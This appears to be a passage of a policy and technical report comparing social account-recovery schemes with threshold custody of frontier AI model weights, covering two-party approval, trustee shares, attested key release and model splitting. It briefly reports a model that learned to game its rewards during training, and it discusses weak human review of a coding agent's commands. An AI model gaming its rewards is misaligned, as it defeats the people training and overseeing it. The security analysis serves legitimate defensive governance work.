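| Bitkey | One, out of up to three | Help in decrypting a backup | No |

Facebook introduced its scheme in 2011 and redesigned it in 2013. According to Gong and Wang, if users could not remember all their trustees, it asked them to name one and then showed them the rest. Facebook later withdrew the feature without giving an official reason. Blessing and colleagues think a 2017 scam that imitated its requests for help may have contributed.

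Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack* (2025) reported that Google launched a similar feature in October 2025. Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* explains the procedure. The locked-out user receives a number that is valid for 15 minutes and gives it to a contact, who has to pick it out from three numbers on their own screen. If Google wants further proof, it puts the account on hold and notifies the owner. A new contact can't help until seven days after accepting the invitation, so a thief who briefly controls an account can't add an accomplice and use them the same day. Google does not offer recovery contacts to accounts in its Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people attackers are especially likely to target.

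The contact holds an encrypted packet and Apple holds the key to it, so neither can recover the data without the other. Because a contact might still pretend to be the owner, Apple also requires a recent device passcode or a security code if the account is in active use. Blessing and colleagues add that Apple asks security questions and appears to impose a delay, but they note that anyone close enough to be a contact can probably answer the questions. Ma and Kleppmann warn that an untrustworthy contact who can get hold of one of the owner's devices could take over the account.

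PreVeil comes closest to Ruth's arrangement. The user's device splits the key with Shamir's method and encrypts each share so that only its assigned approver can open it. PreVeil's servers store the encrypted shares. During a recovery, the approvers decrypt their shares and send them to the user's new device. PreVeil's Admin Console sets a minimum of three approvers and does not allow a group to require all of its members, so one lost approver cannot block a recovery. Companies can also combine groups, for example by requiring three of ten IT administrators plus one of two executives.

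The owner of a Bitkey bitcoin wallet can name up to three recovery contacts, and only one has to help, according to Bitkey (2025). That contact helps to restore the key on the owner's phone, which cannot move the owner's full balance by itself. Blessing and colleagues report instead that Bitkey requires two of three recovery contacts. Bitkey uses "2-of-3" for the keys that move money, which are on the owner's phone, on a separate hardware device and with Block, the company that makes the wallet.

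### The waiting period

A Bitkey owner has to wait seven days to replace the missing hardware key. Block sends notices when the wait begins, every two days after that, and when it ends, at least five in all. The owner can cancel at any point, so a contact who believes an impostor does not immediately cost the owner any money.

If one person starts a recovery with the phone's key and another objects with the hardware key, Block cannot tell which of them is the owner. It cancels the recovery, and anyone who wants to restart it must enter a code sent to the email address or phone number on file. A thief who has taken over the owner's email can't spend the bitcoin with it, but can keep canceling the owner's attempts to recover. Block also acknowledges that the delay fails if someone silences the notices, such as a rogue employee or a government that compels Block to weaken the feature.

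No delay length is ideal. Ethereum IPTF, a group within the Ethereum blockchain project, compares two delays for a scheme with recovery trustees. A 36-hour wait suits owners who need their account back quickly, while a 14-day wait better protects against a thief who has quietly stolen a key.

Even a long delay doesn't help an owner who ignores the notices. Blessing and colleagues cite research in which users often failed to recognize or respond to login warnings. They also note that the protection ends when the owner dies, because nobody is left to object.

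### A PIN and guarded servers instead of friends

Ma and Kleppmann object to giving friends shares of a key because each friend has to judge whether a request is genuine, and a good liar can fool them. In Kintsugi, their password-based design, the holders of the shares respond to anyone and only limit the number of requests, so that an attacker can't try thousands of passwords. Because this takes no judgment, a stranger's server can do it as well as a friend can.

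*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, a similar system built by the messaging service Signal. The user chooses a PIN, and the app divides the secret among three groups of servers. Each group runs in a different company's cloud (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) and uses a different type of enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from its operator. Before sending anything to an enclave, the app checks its attestation, a signed statement about the software the enclave is running.

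A PIN is easy to guess with unlimited attempts, so the servers delete their part of the secret after a fixed number of guesses. An attacker who has broken into two of the three groups still gets only that many guesses. However, all three groups have to be working for anyone to recover a key. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second. By July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

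Signal could have divided the secret among independent organizations instead. Connell and colleagues rejected this because reliable and trustworthy organizations are hard to find and expensive. Signal therefore runs all three groups itself, so Ma and Kleppmann still regard the system as centralized. Shared custody of a model's weights could not rely on a single operator in this way, because its purpose is to prevent any one organization from being in charge.

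If recovery uses a PIN instead of friends, an impostor has no friend to deceive, and the owner doesn't have to call anyone. But Signal can't help a user who forgets the PIN, so its app periodically has users re-enter it. Friends can help an owner who has lost every device and forgotten every password. They may also notice that something is wrong, whereas anyone who has watched the owner type a PIN can use it.

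### Four conditions for social verification

Social verification depends on the account having one known owner. Ruth's trustees knew from the start whose request would count. Verification becomes awkward when two people each have a plausible claim. In that case, Bitkey's procedure for disputed recoveries falls back on an email address or a phone number.

Who is asking must also be the only thing the trustees have to decide. Once Ruth's brother recognized her voice, he had no reason to consider what she would do with the photographs. Microsoft's website asked trustees why they wanted a code, but only to find out how the request had reached them.

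Trustees also need to know the owner personally. Brainard and colleagues warned that vouching offers little security if helpers respond to strangers on the phone. Ruth's friend could ask about a birthday dinner because she had been there. The calls in the 2009 study show that even such a relationship gives limited protection against the owner's spouse or an old friend.

Finally, the owner must receive the notices, understand them and have a way to cancel during the delay. She must be able to cancel before any harm is done, which is why Bitkey moves no money until the seven days are over.

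## Who would hold the shares of a frontier model, and what they would approve

Ruth's trustees had no connection to the company that stored her photographs. In the closest arrangement that an AI company has described for its weights, an employee who wants access needs a colleague's approval, and no outsiders are involved.

### A colleague's approval

*Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues for two-party control, citing the example of vaults that open only when two people turn two keys. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets in for a limited time. The post calls for the rule to cover every system that helps to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and suggests that governments could begin by requiring it of the AI companies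 they buy from.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied the rule to its own weights, as one of more than 100 controls under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee identifies herself with a physical security key, explains why she needs the weights, and waits for a second person to authorize the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to get the weights.

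Anthropic has been slower to abolish standing access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that a security drive begun in April had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some standing access therefore remained almost three years after the post that argued against it. Automated accounts are probably harder to remove, because the servers that run Claude have to load the weights without waiting for someone to approve it.

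### Which insiders count

In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it. The promise does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. Two-party control applies to people who request access, so everyone subject to it is a sophisticated insider by this definition. It may well stop some of them, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop such insiders.

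The definition led to a public dispute in late 2025. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and under the standard it had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. A critic argued that this had to include teams at the three cloud companies, whose executives could give them physical access to the machines, and that Anthropic probably could not keep them out. Anthropic staff replied that an amendment of May 2025 had already excluded this threat along with sophisticated insiders, and that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in the cloud as it did everywhere else. The critic thought it was a stretch to call another company's executives insiders. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to hardware designed to prevent any operator from reading a customer's data, but the critic doubted that it would withstand a skilled team with unlimited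 time at the machine.

Under shared custody, the same question would come up for every trustee, since whoever runs the machines may be able to take the weights without anyone else's share.

The exclusions remained in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, says that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment in security than the company has made. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the same exclusions in the next edition. That edition still listed two-party approval among its ten controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which. The company also said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. This fits the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which estimates that frontier companies are at roughly RAND's SL3.

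### Custodians in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force has published a preliminary version of stricter rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force is a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard's acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former holder of that post at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees, though according to the draft they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

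The draft calls for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, the most closely vetted of five classes of staff. A company can enforce this with approval software or by giving each person only part of a key, which would be secret sharing within one firm.

Custodians fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, sit for interviews, and are screened again every 13 months. The company monitors their work intensively and restricts what they may do after they leave. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that private vetting can stop the best-resourced states, and say companies may need government help.

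Requiring a custodian also reduces the number of possible conspiracies. If 100 employees can approve each other's requests, any of 4,950 pairs could obtain the weights together. If five of the 100 are custodians and every pair must include at least one, 485 pairs remain.

### Why two employees are not two independent parties

The members of all 485 pairs still work for the same company. Its chief executive can instruct both members of a pair, a court order served on the company applies to both, and a flaw in its login system can expose both accounts. The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the approvers to reduce collusion. Rotation makes it harder to find a lasting accomplice, but the new approvers still work for the same company.

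Two-party control protects a company against its employees much better than it protects outsiders against the company, because the company also writes the rule. Like Microsoft with Hotmail's three recovery codes, it can waive the second approval if only its own software requires one. Anthropic's February report describes the lists of required controls in its earlier policies as "overly rigid", and Anthropic now presents its plans for better security as public goals rather than hard commitments. There may be good reasons for that flexibility, but a trustee's refusal has to remain effective even when the company would prefer otherwise.

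A body with some distance from management would be a more independent trustee. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be a check on the company, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A trustee with a share could prevent a decision that a reviewer could only criticize.

### Nine founding countries, six shares

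Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) includes a plan for dividing custody among governments. It proposes that a group of democracies jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organization, and would contract the development to one or more existing AI companies.

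Under the custody rule, "if technically feasible", the project encrypts the weights and gives each founding member a part, and nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. A footnote suggests Shamir's scheme, which the founders could apply to the decryption key alone.

The draft treaty attached to the plan names nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Decryption requires two thirds of the founders, so any six can decrypt the weights and any four can block decryption. The first five countries already share intelligence with each other, so the nine are less independent than they look.

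Forethought wants the rule to guard against the United States defecting. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the US government might seize the data centers once the project had built AGI. The United States would hold one of the nine shares, so it would need five partners to open the stored weights. The rule does not by itself protect a copy already running in an American data center.

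The United States might object that the rule also lets its partners decrypt the weights without its consent, since 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders leave it out. A two-layer split could require the American share plus any five others, which would leave 56 possible groups but give the United States a veto. The choice is political, and Forethought puts political feasibility first among its aims.

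These shares are separate from votes. Votes in the project's ordinary decisions are allocated by investment, and the United States has 52%, enough to carry most of those decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits both that condition and the rule about splitting the weights. Countries that signed it as written would have votes but no shares. Shares matter because a government that controls the data centers can ignore a vote it has lost, but it cannot decrypt a stored file without enough shares.

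In the Forethought plan, the author expects many of the details to be wrong, does not plan to take the work further, and acknowledges that involving more parties could make security harder. Each founder would need people to look after its share. If using a share required two officials, a release by six founders would involve at least 12 people. An attacker could choose the six founders with the weakest vetting.

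### Account recovery and weight custody, part by part

| Part | Ruth's account | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the key | Her phone does it, and needs the key anyway | The developer starts with unencrypted weights, so trustees must trust or inspect it |
| Making the request | One owner, known in advance | Officers of a company, or of a joint project |
| Checking it | Trustees recognize Ruth | Trustees check the officer's authority, the purpose and the receiving machines |
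| Approving it | Friends with no use for the photographs | Companies and governments with interests of their own |
| Waiting | Ruth can cancel | Trustees must watch on behalf of people who get no notice |
| Using the result | Ruth may do as she likes | The approval covers one use, but the key permits any |

Without extra arrangements, a frontier model meets none of the four conditions that made social verification work for Ruth.

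It can be unclear who has the authority to request the weights on a company's behalf. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. If the board and Altman's side had each asked trustees for the weights during those days, the trustees would have needed a way to choose between them. In Forethought's plan, the joint organization owns the models, but its founding countries govern it, so the same countries would help make requests and approve them.

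Trustees can partly solve this problem by agreeing in advance which officers may submit a request, and by releasing nothing while any two of those officers disagree. Waiting is reasonable if the model's existing copies keep running, but it is riskier after a disaster, when the disputed request may be the only way to restore a service that people depend on.

Once trustees have confirmed the officer's authority, they must also decide whether the stated purpose is acceptable and whether it is the real one. Anthropic's approvers already receive a justification, but they work at the same company as the person making the request and can ask colleagues about it. An official in another country may struggle to tell an ordinary safety test from an attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

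Trustees can more easily check facts, such as which file the requester wants, which machines will receive it and what software those machines run. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to provide attestations that a remote party can verify before sending anything sensitive. An attestation could tie the trustees' release of a model to a particular device, as the spoken code does for Apple's recovery contacts. It would not reveal what the operators intend to do with the model.

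**Rivals as trustees.** Governments and companies don't know each other the way Ruth's friends know her, and some of them compete. A rival developer could refuse a request just to delay a product launch, and it would learn something about its competitor's plans from each request. Competition authorities might also object to companies approving each other's products. But a rival has a strong motive to look for flaws in a request and little motive to help its competitor misuse a model in secret. With a six-of-nine threshold, up to three rival companies could hold shares without being able to block a release on their own.

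Ruth receives the notices about her account and would lose her own data, so she has reason to object. If a developer's executives misuse a model, the notices may go to those same executives, while the people they harm are told nothing. A waiting period therefore needs someone other than the requester to read the notices and have the power to stop the release.

Even a company that takes monitoring seriously can miss a problem for months. According to the blogger's account of the August report, traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If a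 model's trustees relied on the requester's own logs, they could miss a release in the same way. Notices should reach them through a system the requester cannot switch off, and the waiting period should begin only when enough trustees to block the release have confirmed receipt.

### Making the delay binding

Bitkey can make a thief wait seven days because the company behind the wallet holds one of the keys. A model's trustees have to enforce the wait themselves, because if six founders sent their shares on the first day and asked the recipient to wait a week, the recipient could restore the key immediately.

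Trustees can avoid this by signing their approval at the start and sending their shares only after the objection period. A trustee who learns something troubling during that period keeps the share. One withdrawal stops the release if exactly six of the nine trustees approved, but it takes three if eight approved. No trustee needs a special veto, and an objector who wants to stop a popular request has to persuade others.

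The length of the period should depend on what the objectors have to do. A friend can call Ruth in five minutes, but a government may need to consult its technical experts and lawyers. Fourteen days, the longer of the two delays that Ethereum IPTF compared for cryptocurrency accounts, seems a more realistic starting point than 36 hours. In its text on dual authorization, NIST warns against obstructing an immediate response that public safety requires, so some emergencies would need a shorter period. That exception is a risk, because an impostor or a dishonest executive would claim an emergency.

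Stopping a model should not require the same quorum. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. The project could recover from a mistaken shutdown, even an expensive one, but nobody can take back leaked weights.

### Which acts are rare and slow enough

Trustees who have to approve too many requests will probably stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's February report describes a similar problem among employees who use its coding agent. They usually see unfamiliar commands before the agent runs them, and can refuse. This review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost all the commands are harmless and people grow careless. Reviewing access to weights is a different task, but a trustee who received 40 routine requests a day would probably become careless too.

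Thiergart and colleagues list the work that needs direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning, running the model, and research into its internal workings. This work goes on constantly, so a quorum of outside trustees cannot approve each session. Day-to-day access has to stay under the developer's own two-party control, preferably inside facilities the trustees have approved. The trustees' shares are more useful for a few less frequent acts.

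**Restoring a backup** is closest to what Ruth did. After a fire or an attack, the developer asks for the key to a stored copy, and trustees can check that the same model is going back to an approved site. These requests should be very rare, because it would take an extraordinary accident to lose every working copy of a model that runs in several companies' clouds. Developers also go back to saved versions for ordinary reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that it was learning to game its rewards. A seven-day objection period would have lasted longer than the discarded training. Trustees should therefore control the long-term backup and leave saved versions from training to the developer.

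**Moving a copy** to a new facility is also slow enough for trustees to approve, at least under the SL5 draft. The draft keeps each group of machines with access to the weights in a single building and limits how much data can leave over the network. Larger transfers travel on encrypted disks. The trustees could withhold the key until the disk arrives and the receiving machines pass their checks, so a thief who stole the disk in transit couldn't read it. A commercial model may run in many data centers, and approving each transfer separately would be tedious, so trustees could approve a list of sites when they approve the model and consider additions individually.

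**Starting a deployment** deserves the share holders' attention most often. Anthropic's February report lists 19 models, from the first Claude in 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, or about six a year. A group of governments could handle approvals at that rate. Developers can also wait when they think the risk justifies it. According to the blogger's account, Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release because of its hacking ability until safeguards were ready for a public version, Fable 5.

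Trustees would have to approve a model before the developer's own staff start using it, because approval at the public launch would come too late. Anthropic deploys its frontier models internally before it sells them, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to automating its own AI research as a primary use case for SL5. A model doing that research could be enormously valuable, or dangerous, even if it were never sold.

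**Fine-tuning**, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, is too frequent for case-by-case approval, and most of it is harmless. But the trustees would want to discuss some versions. Anthropic makes versions of Claude for US national security work that refuse fewer requests, and according to its February report, it does not currently monitor how customers use them. A foreign trustee would probably want a say in such a version, and the American government would probably not want it to have one. A workable rule might let the developer fine-tune freely inside an approved facility but require new approval before it deploys a version with weaker safeguards or sends one elsewhere.

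**Publication** is the clearest case for a quorum. A developer publishes a given set of weights only once, nobody can undo it, and waiting another month seldom does much harm. Publication could reasonably require approval from more trustees than the other acts do, perhaps eight of nine.

Secret sharing cannot by itself enforce the higher threshold for publication, because any six shares restore the same key, whatever the six trustees thought they were approving. Encrypting a second copy of the weights with a threshold of eight would not help, because six trustees could still decrypt the first copy. The higher threshold works only if the machines that receive the key for other purposes prevent anyone from taking the weights out.

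### One approval record

Trustees who judge a purpose need a precise statement of what they are approving. A record for restoring a backup might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model hash | Fingerprint of the exact weights file |
| Purpose | Restore service after a fire; no fine-tuning, no publication |
| Destination | One named data center, with attestations for its machines and software |
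| Expiry | Approval lapses if unused after 10 days; restored copy deleted after 30 |
| Objection period | 14 days, starting when at least four of nine trustees confirm receipt |

The expiry clock should start when the objection period ends, since otherwise this approval would lapse before anyone could use it. Each trustee signs the whole record, so the requester cannot use an approval for one data center at another.

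A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so an approval for a tested model does not cover a version that someone fine-tuned afterwards. But the hash identifies only the weights, and according to the blogger's account, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them. Two requests could therefore include the same hash even though one is for a public product with extensive filters and the other is for a model with far fewer. The record also has to identify the surrounding software, so the destination entry includes it.

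The expiry entry is the hardest to enforce. Trustees can refuse to send shares after an approval lapses, but they cannot delete a copy that the recipient has already decrypted. A recipient approved to use the weights for 30 days can therefore keep them indefinitely, unless the receiving machines prevent copying and delete the weights when the approval expires.

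## What the threshold protects once the weights are running

A share gives its holder control over an encrypted file, but a model has to be decrypted before anyone can run it.

### From an encrypted file to a working model

Once six of the nine trustees have sent their shares, the servers decrypt the file and load it into the memory of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do a model's arithmetic. Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte model, would fill 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips then multiply each user's input by the weights, which ordinary chips can do only if the weights are unencrypted. No trustee takes part in producing an answer, even if the trustees released the file by threshold decryption.

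After a bad recovery, a new key at least protects whatever Ruth adds to her account later. A finished model has no later additions, so a thief who copies the decrypted weights has all of it. The trustees can use a new key for the next version, but they cannot revoke the copy, because the thief can run it without them.

Forethought proposed an international project with half of its computing power on American soil. Suppose the project has been running its model in American data centers for a year when the US government seizes them, and the other eight founders refuse to send any more shares. Their refusal keeps the stored backups locked, along with any newer version that has not yet reached American machines. But the copies already in memory keep running, and engineers who control the buildings may be able to save them to disk.

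Restarts give the trustees a little leverage. Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a machine that never stored the key needs the trustees to supply it again. But a government that had planned the seizure would save a copy of the weights before any restart. Withholding shares stops the host country only if something else keeps the weights from leaving the machines.

### Sending the key only to approved chips

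Trustees can refuse to send a key to any machine that has not proved what software it is running. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on hardware designed to keep operators from looking inside, released an open specification for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is partly meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running a frontier model on infrastructure they control, including clouds that must stay within one country's borders (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The host country in Forethought's plan would be such a customer.

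*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes how a machine obtains the key to a model's weights. The model's builder and a custodian first sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists each approved software version by its measurement (a cryptographic fingerprint). A machine that wants to run the model requests a single-use challenge from the custodian's key broker, the server that guards the key. The machine's chips return an attestation covering the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and looks for the measurement in the manifest. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only this machine can read it, and a thief who passes on the machine's attestation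 cannot.

A group of trustees could adapt this so that no single custodian holds the key. Each trustee would run a broker, make the same checks and encrypt one share of the key for the approved machine. The complete key would then exist only inside the protected part of that machine, where in principle no administrator could copy it.

The specification also makes permission temporary. A machine must renew its authorization at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key. With daily renewal and a threshold of six out of nine, any four founders could shut down a running model by declining to renew. Wiping the key does not erase the decrypted weights, which are also in memory, so the approved software has to erase them too. Siddique warns that the specification's reference code cannot by itself guarantee that a production machine's memory is clean.

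OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but Siddique's run of the public demonstration used synthetic attestations. In that run, the broker released a placeholder key to the approved software and refused it to an altered version. All 91 public tests passed, but as Pogorelec points out, none verifies a GPU's cryptographic evidence. The tests show that the decision rules work, which is much easier to establish than the security of the chips.

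Attestation reduces speed only slightly. NVIDIA reports that its protected mode runs models at up to 98% of normal performance, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which secure hardware reduced performance by less than 7%.

The larger problem is that trustees still have to trust the software, because a measurement identifies it without showing that it is safe. If the approved program includes a function for exporting the weights, the attested copy includes it too, so trustees would have to review the code before signing the manifest.

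They would also have to trust the chips, and Thiergart and colleagues list several ways current accelerators fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor can expose the accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) likewise describes NVIDIA's protection as unable to operate without the processor's. Current chips also lack a defense against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to leak data. One possible remedy is to allow only larger blocks of code that reviewers have checked as a whole.

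If a model needs 20 chips, the connections between them are another weak point. The SL5 draft requires encryption on these connections. According to NVIDIA, the protected mode for eight-chip H100 and H200 systems omits this encryption to improve performance. Newer eight-chip Blackwell systems include it, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area spanning 72 Rubin chips.

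The worst gap for a seized data center is that the commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. A government in control of the building has the machines, specialist laboratories and as much time as it likes. Pogorelec adds that a broker cannot distinguish a genuine attestation from one signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip. One successful extraction could therefore deceive all nine trustees if they all accept evidence from that chip. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that resist tampering and perhaps erase their secrets when they detect it, but warn that such features take years to develop.

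The chip maker also has to be trustworthy. In the SL5 draft, accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and that firmware controls all the other protections. If the American government seized the data centers, it might order NVIDIA, an American company, to sign firmware that switched the protections off.

### Giving each party some of the layers

Each layer of a model works on the output of the one before. If no party has all the layers, no party can run the model alone. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing a model this way and tested how well the division protects it.

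In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations, and Bob completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections that Alice needs to adjust her layer. Either can stop the model at any time by no longer taking part. The method adds little overhead because the parties do the same arithmetic as before and only have to exchange activations.

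But Bob could try to replace Alice's layer. To find out how hard that would be, Martic and colleagues trained several models, reset one layer of each to random values, and retrained them. They divided the number of steps retraining took to reach a given performance by the number the original training took. A result of 100% means that having the other layers saves the attacker no training steps. They assumed that the attacker has all the original training data, or the simulator in which the model learned.

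The table gives the median cost of restoring full performance, using whichever main retraining method was cheaper. Costs are given as ranges because they varied with which layer the attacker lacked.

| Model | Task | Cost of full recovery, relative to original training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognizing images | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Recognizing images | 34–36% |
| A3C | Playing Atari games | 11–66% |
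| Rainbow, attacker has no record of past play | Playing Atari games | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, attacker has the record | Playing Atari games | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | Navigating 3D environments | 39–51% |

The size of the missing layer hardly affected how much training was needed to replace it. AlexNet's largest layer has 480 times as many weights as its first, yet replacing either took about 40% of the original training. A trustee holding a small layer could therefore provide as much protection as one holding a large layer. Models that had learned by trial and error were generally harder to restore than the image models, because a damaged model plays badly and so collects poor experience to learn from.

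A slightly worse copy took much less training. ResNet50 recovered 90% of its improvement over an untrained model with between 2% and 15% of the training originally needed to reach that level. This is a bad sign for language models, which also pass information around layers as well as through them. Martic and colleagues suggest that this design spreads what the model has learned more evenly across layers, which makes a single layer easier to replace.

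Even the figures for full recovery are upper limits, and the researchers thought much faster methods probably existed. The retraining schedule may explain part of the result for ResNet50. The researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, after 20,000 of 60,000 retraining steps. Whichever layer was missing, the model recovered fully shortly after that change, at about 35% of the original training compute. An attacker who lowered the rate earlier might have finished sooner.

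If the 40% figure applied to GPT-4, whose training reportedly cost $78 million, a party with all but one layer could restore the model for about $31 million. That exceeds the $10 million budget of RAND's OC4 attackers, but an OC5 state could easily afford it. The 40% figure comes from image and game models far smaller than GPT-4, so $31 million indicates only the rough scale of the expense.

Splitting also fits badly with a threshold. If nine founders each hold different layers, the model can't answer unless all nine take part. To let any six founders run it, but no fewer, the project would have to copy layers in the pattern of Shamir's locks. That takes 126 pieces, each held by four founders, and every founder would hold 56 of them. Any five founders who conspired would be missing only one piece, and the experiments suggest they may be able to afford to replace it.

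Later work on language models has exposed other weaknesses. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed methods for running transformers, the type of model behind current language models, on hidden data. They report severe attacks on schemes that split or scramble a model without encrypting it. In one, the attackers reconstructed users' inputs from the activations the parties exchanged, so Bob might be able to read what Alice's users had typed. In another, the attackers recovered weights that a scheme had shuffled to hide them. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) still listed shared model governance as an unsolved problem.

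### Calculating with weights that nobody can read

In a stronger, cryptographic form of splitting, the parties compute on shares of the weights and never combine them. Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 17, one weight is 11, and two trustees hold the shares 4 and 7, which add up to 11. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each trustee multiplies their own share by 3, which gives 12 and 4. These add up to 16, which is 11 × 3 modulo 17, so the trustees get the correct result without either of them seeing the weight.

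This technique is called secure multiparty computation. It requires much more communication after the first layer, because the intermediate results could reveal the weights and must also stay in shares. Multiplying two shared numbers requires the trustees to exchange messages. Some steps take several rounds of messages, including softmax, which a language model uses to decide how much attention to give each word. The trustees must repeat all of this in every layer for every token.

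Homomorphic encryption replaces most of the messages with more computation. One computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. If the trustees held shares of the decryption key, a threshold of them would have to help decrypt each answer, so they could stop the model at any moment.

Both techniques remain far too slow for a frontier model. *From Models to Services*, a review from November 2026, reports that PUMA, a system that divides the work among three parties, takes about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Trusted Model Environment* cites the same figure for Meta's LLaMA-7B, and about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a rival system. At PUMA's speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

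Systems from 2026 are much faster, but on easier tasks. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers processed 128 tokens of input with BERT-large, a language model from 2018 with about 340 million parameters. They took three seconds and exchanged 2.4 gigabytes, or about 19 megabytes per token. That one run also needed 37 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance. BERT-large does not generate text, so these figures leave out the slow work of writing an answer one token at a time.

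*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption with the larger Llama-3-8B, processing an encrypted 128-token prompt in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs. The encryption hides the user's prompt from the company running the model, but the weights stay readable on the company's machines, so the result is not progress on custody. Hiding the weights too would require multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, which adds a computationally intensive step that multiplying by a readable weight avoids.

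The largest model in the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed had 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many. For a model with around 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing per token, with gigabytes of traffic while it runs and terabytes for the initial setup. Most of the systems also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can. Protection against parties who cheat has considerably higher overhead.

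### A small but necessary part at a joint site

As a compromise, the founders could keep only a few layers at a site they monitor together, outside the country where most of the computing takes place. For every token, the American data centers would send activations to the joint site, which would run them through its layers and return the result. The founders could count the tokens, investigate a sudden rise in use, and stop the model by switching off the site.

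The delay would be tolerable. If the site were 3,000 kilometers away, a round trip through optical fiber would take about 30 milliseconds. One round trip per token would add about 15 seconds to a 500-token answer. That would annoy a person waiting for a reply but matter less for research that runs overnight.

The traffic is heavier. Suppose the activations for each token consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. A group of data centers generating a million tokens a second would need to send about 130 gigabits a second to the joint site, which a specialized link could carry.

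This arrangement has the same weakness as splitting, but to a greater degree. The host country would have most of the model and would see every input to and output from the missing layers. At a million tokens a second, it would collect 86 billion of these examples a day, which it could use to train replacement layers. Martic and colleagues mention that access to past activations would help an attacker, but their experiments did not provide it. The founders' control over a given version of the model would therefore weaken the longer the host used it. The protection might last months or only days, and the founders would need to test this on the actual model before relying on it.

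If the joint site's operators could reconstruct prompts from the activations, as the attacks on split models suggest, they would have more than a count and could check what the host was using the model for. They could also read ordinary users' private requests, so the founders would need rules about who may read the prompts.

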